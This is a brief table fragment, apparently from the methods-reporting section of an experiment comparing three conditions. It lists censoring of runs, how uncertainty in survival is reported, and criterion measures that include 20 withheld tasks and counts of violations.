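| Censoring | Nine of A's runs, six of B's and eight of C's reached the limit; no operator stops or technical failures |
| Uncertainty | Intervals for differences in survival, the day of every death, and results for each world |
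| Criterion measures | The 20 withheld tasks and their pass rule; the definition of a violation, the counts and the number of opportunities |
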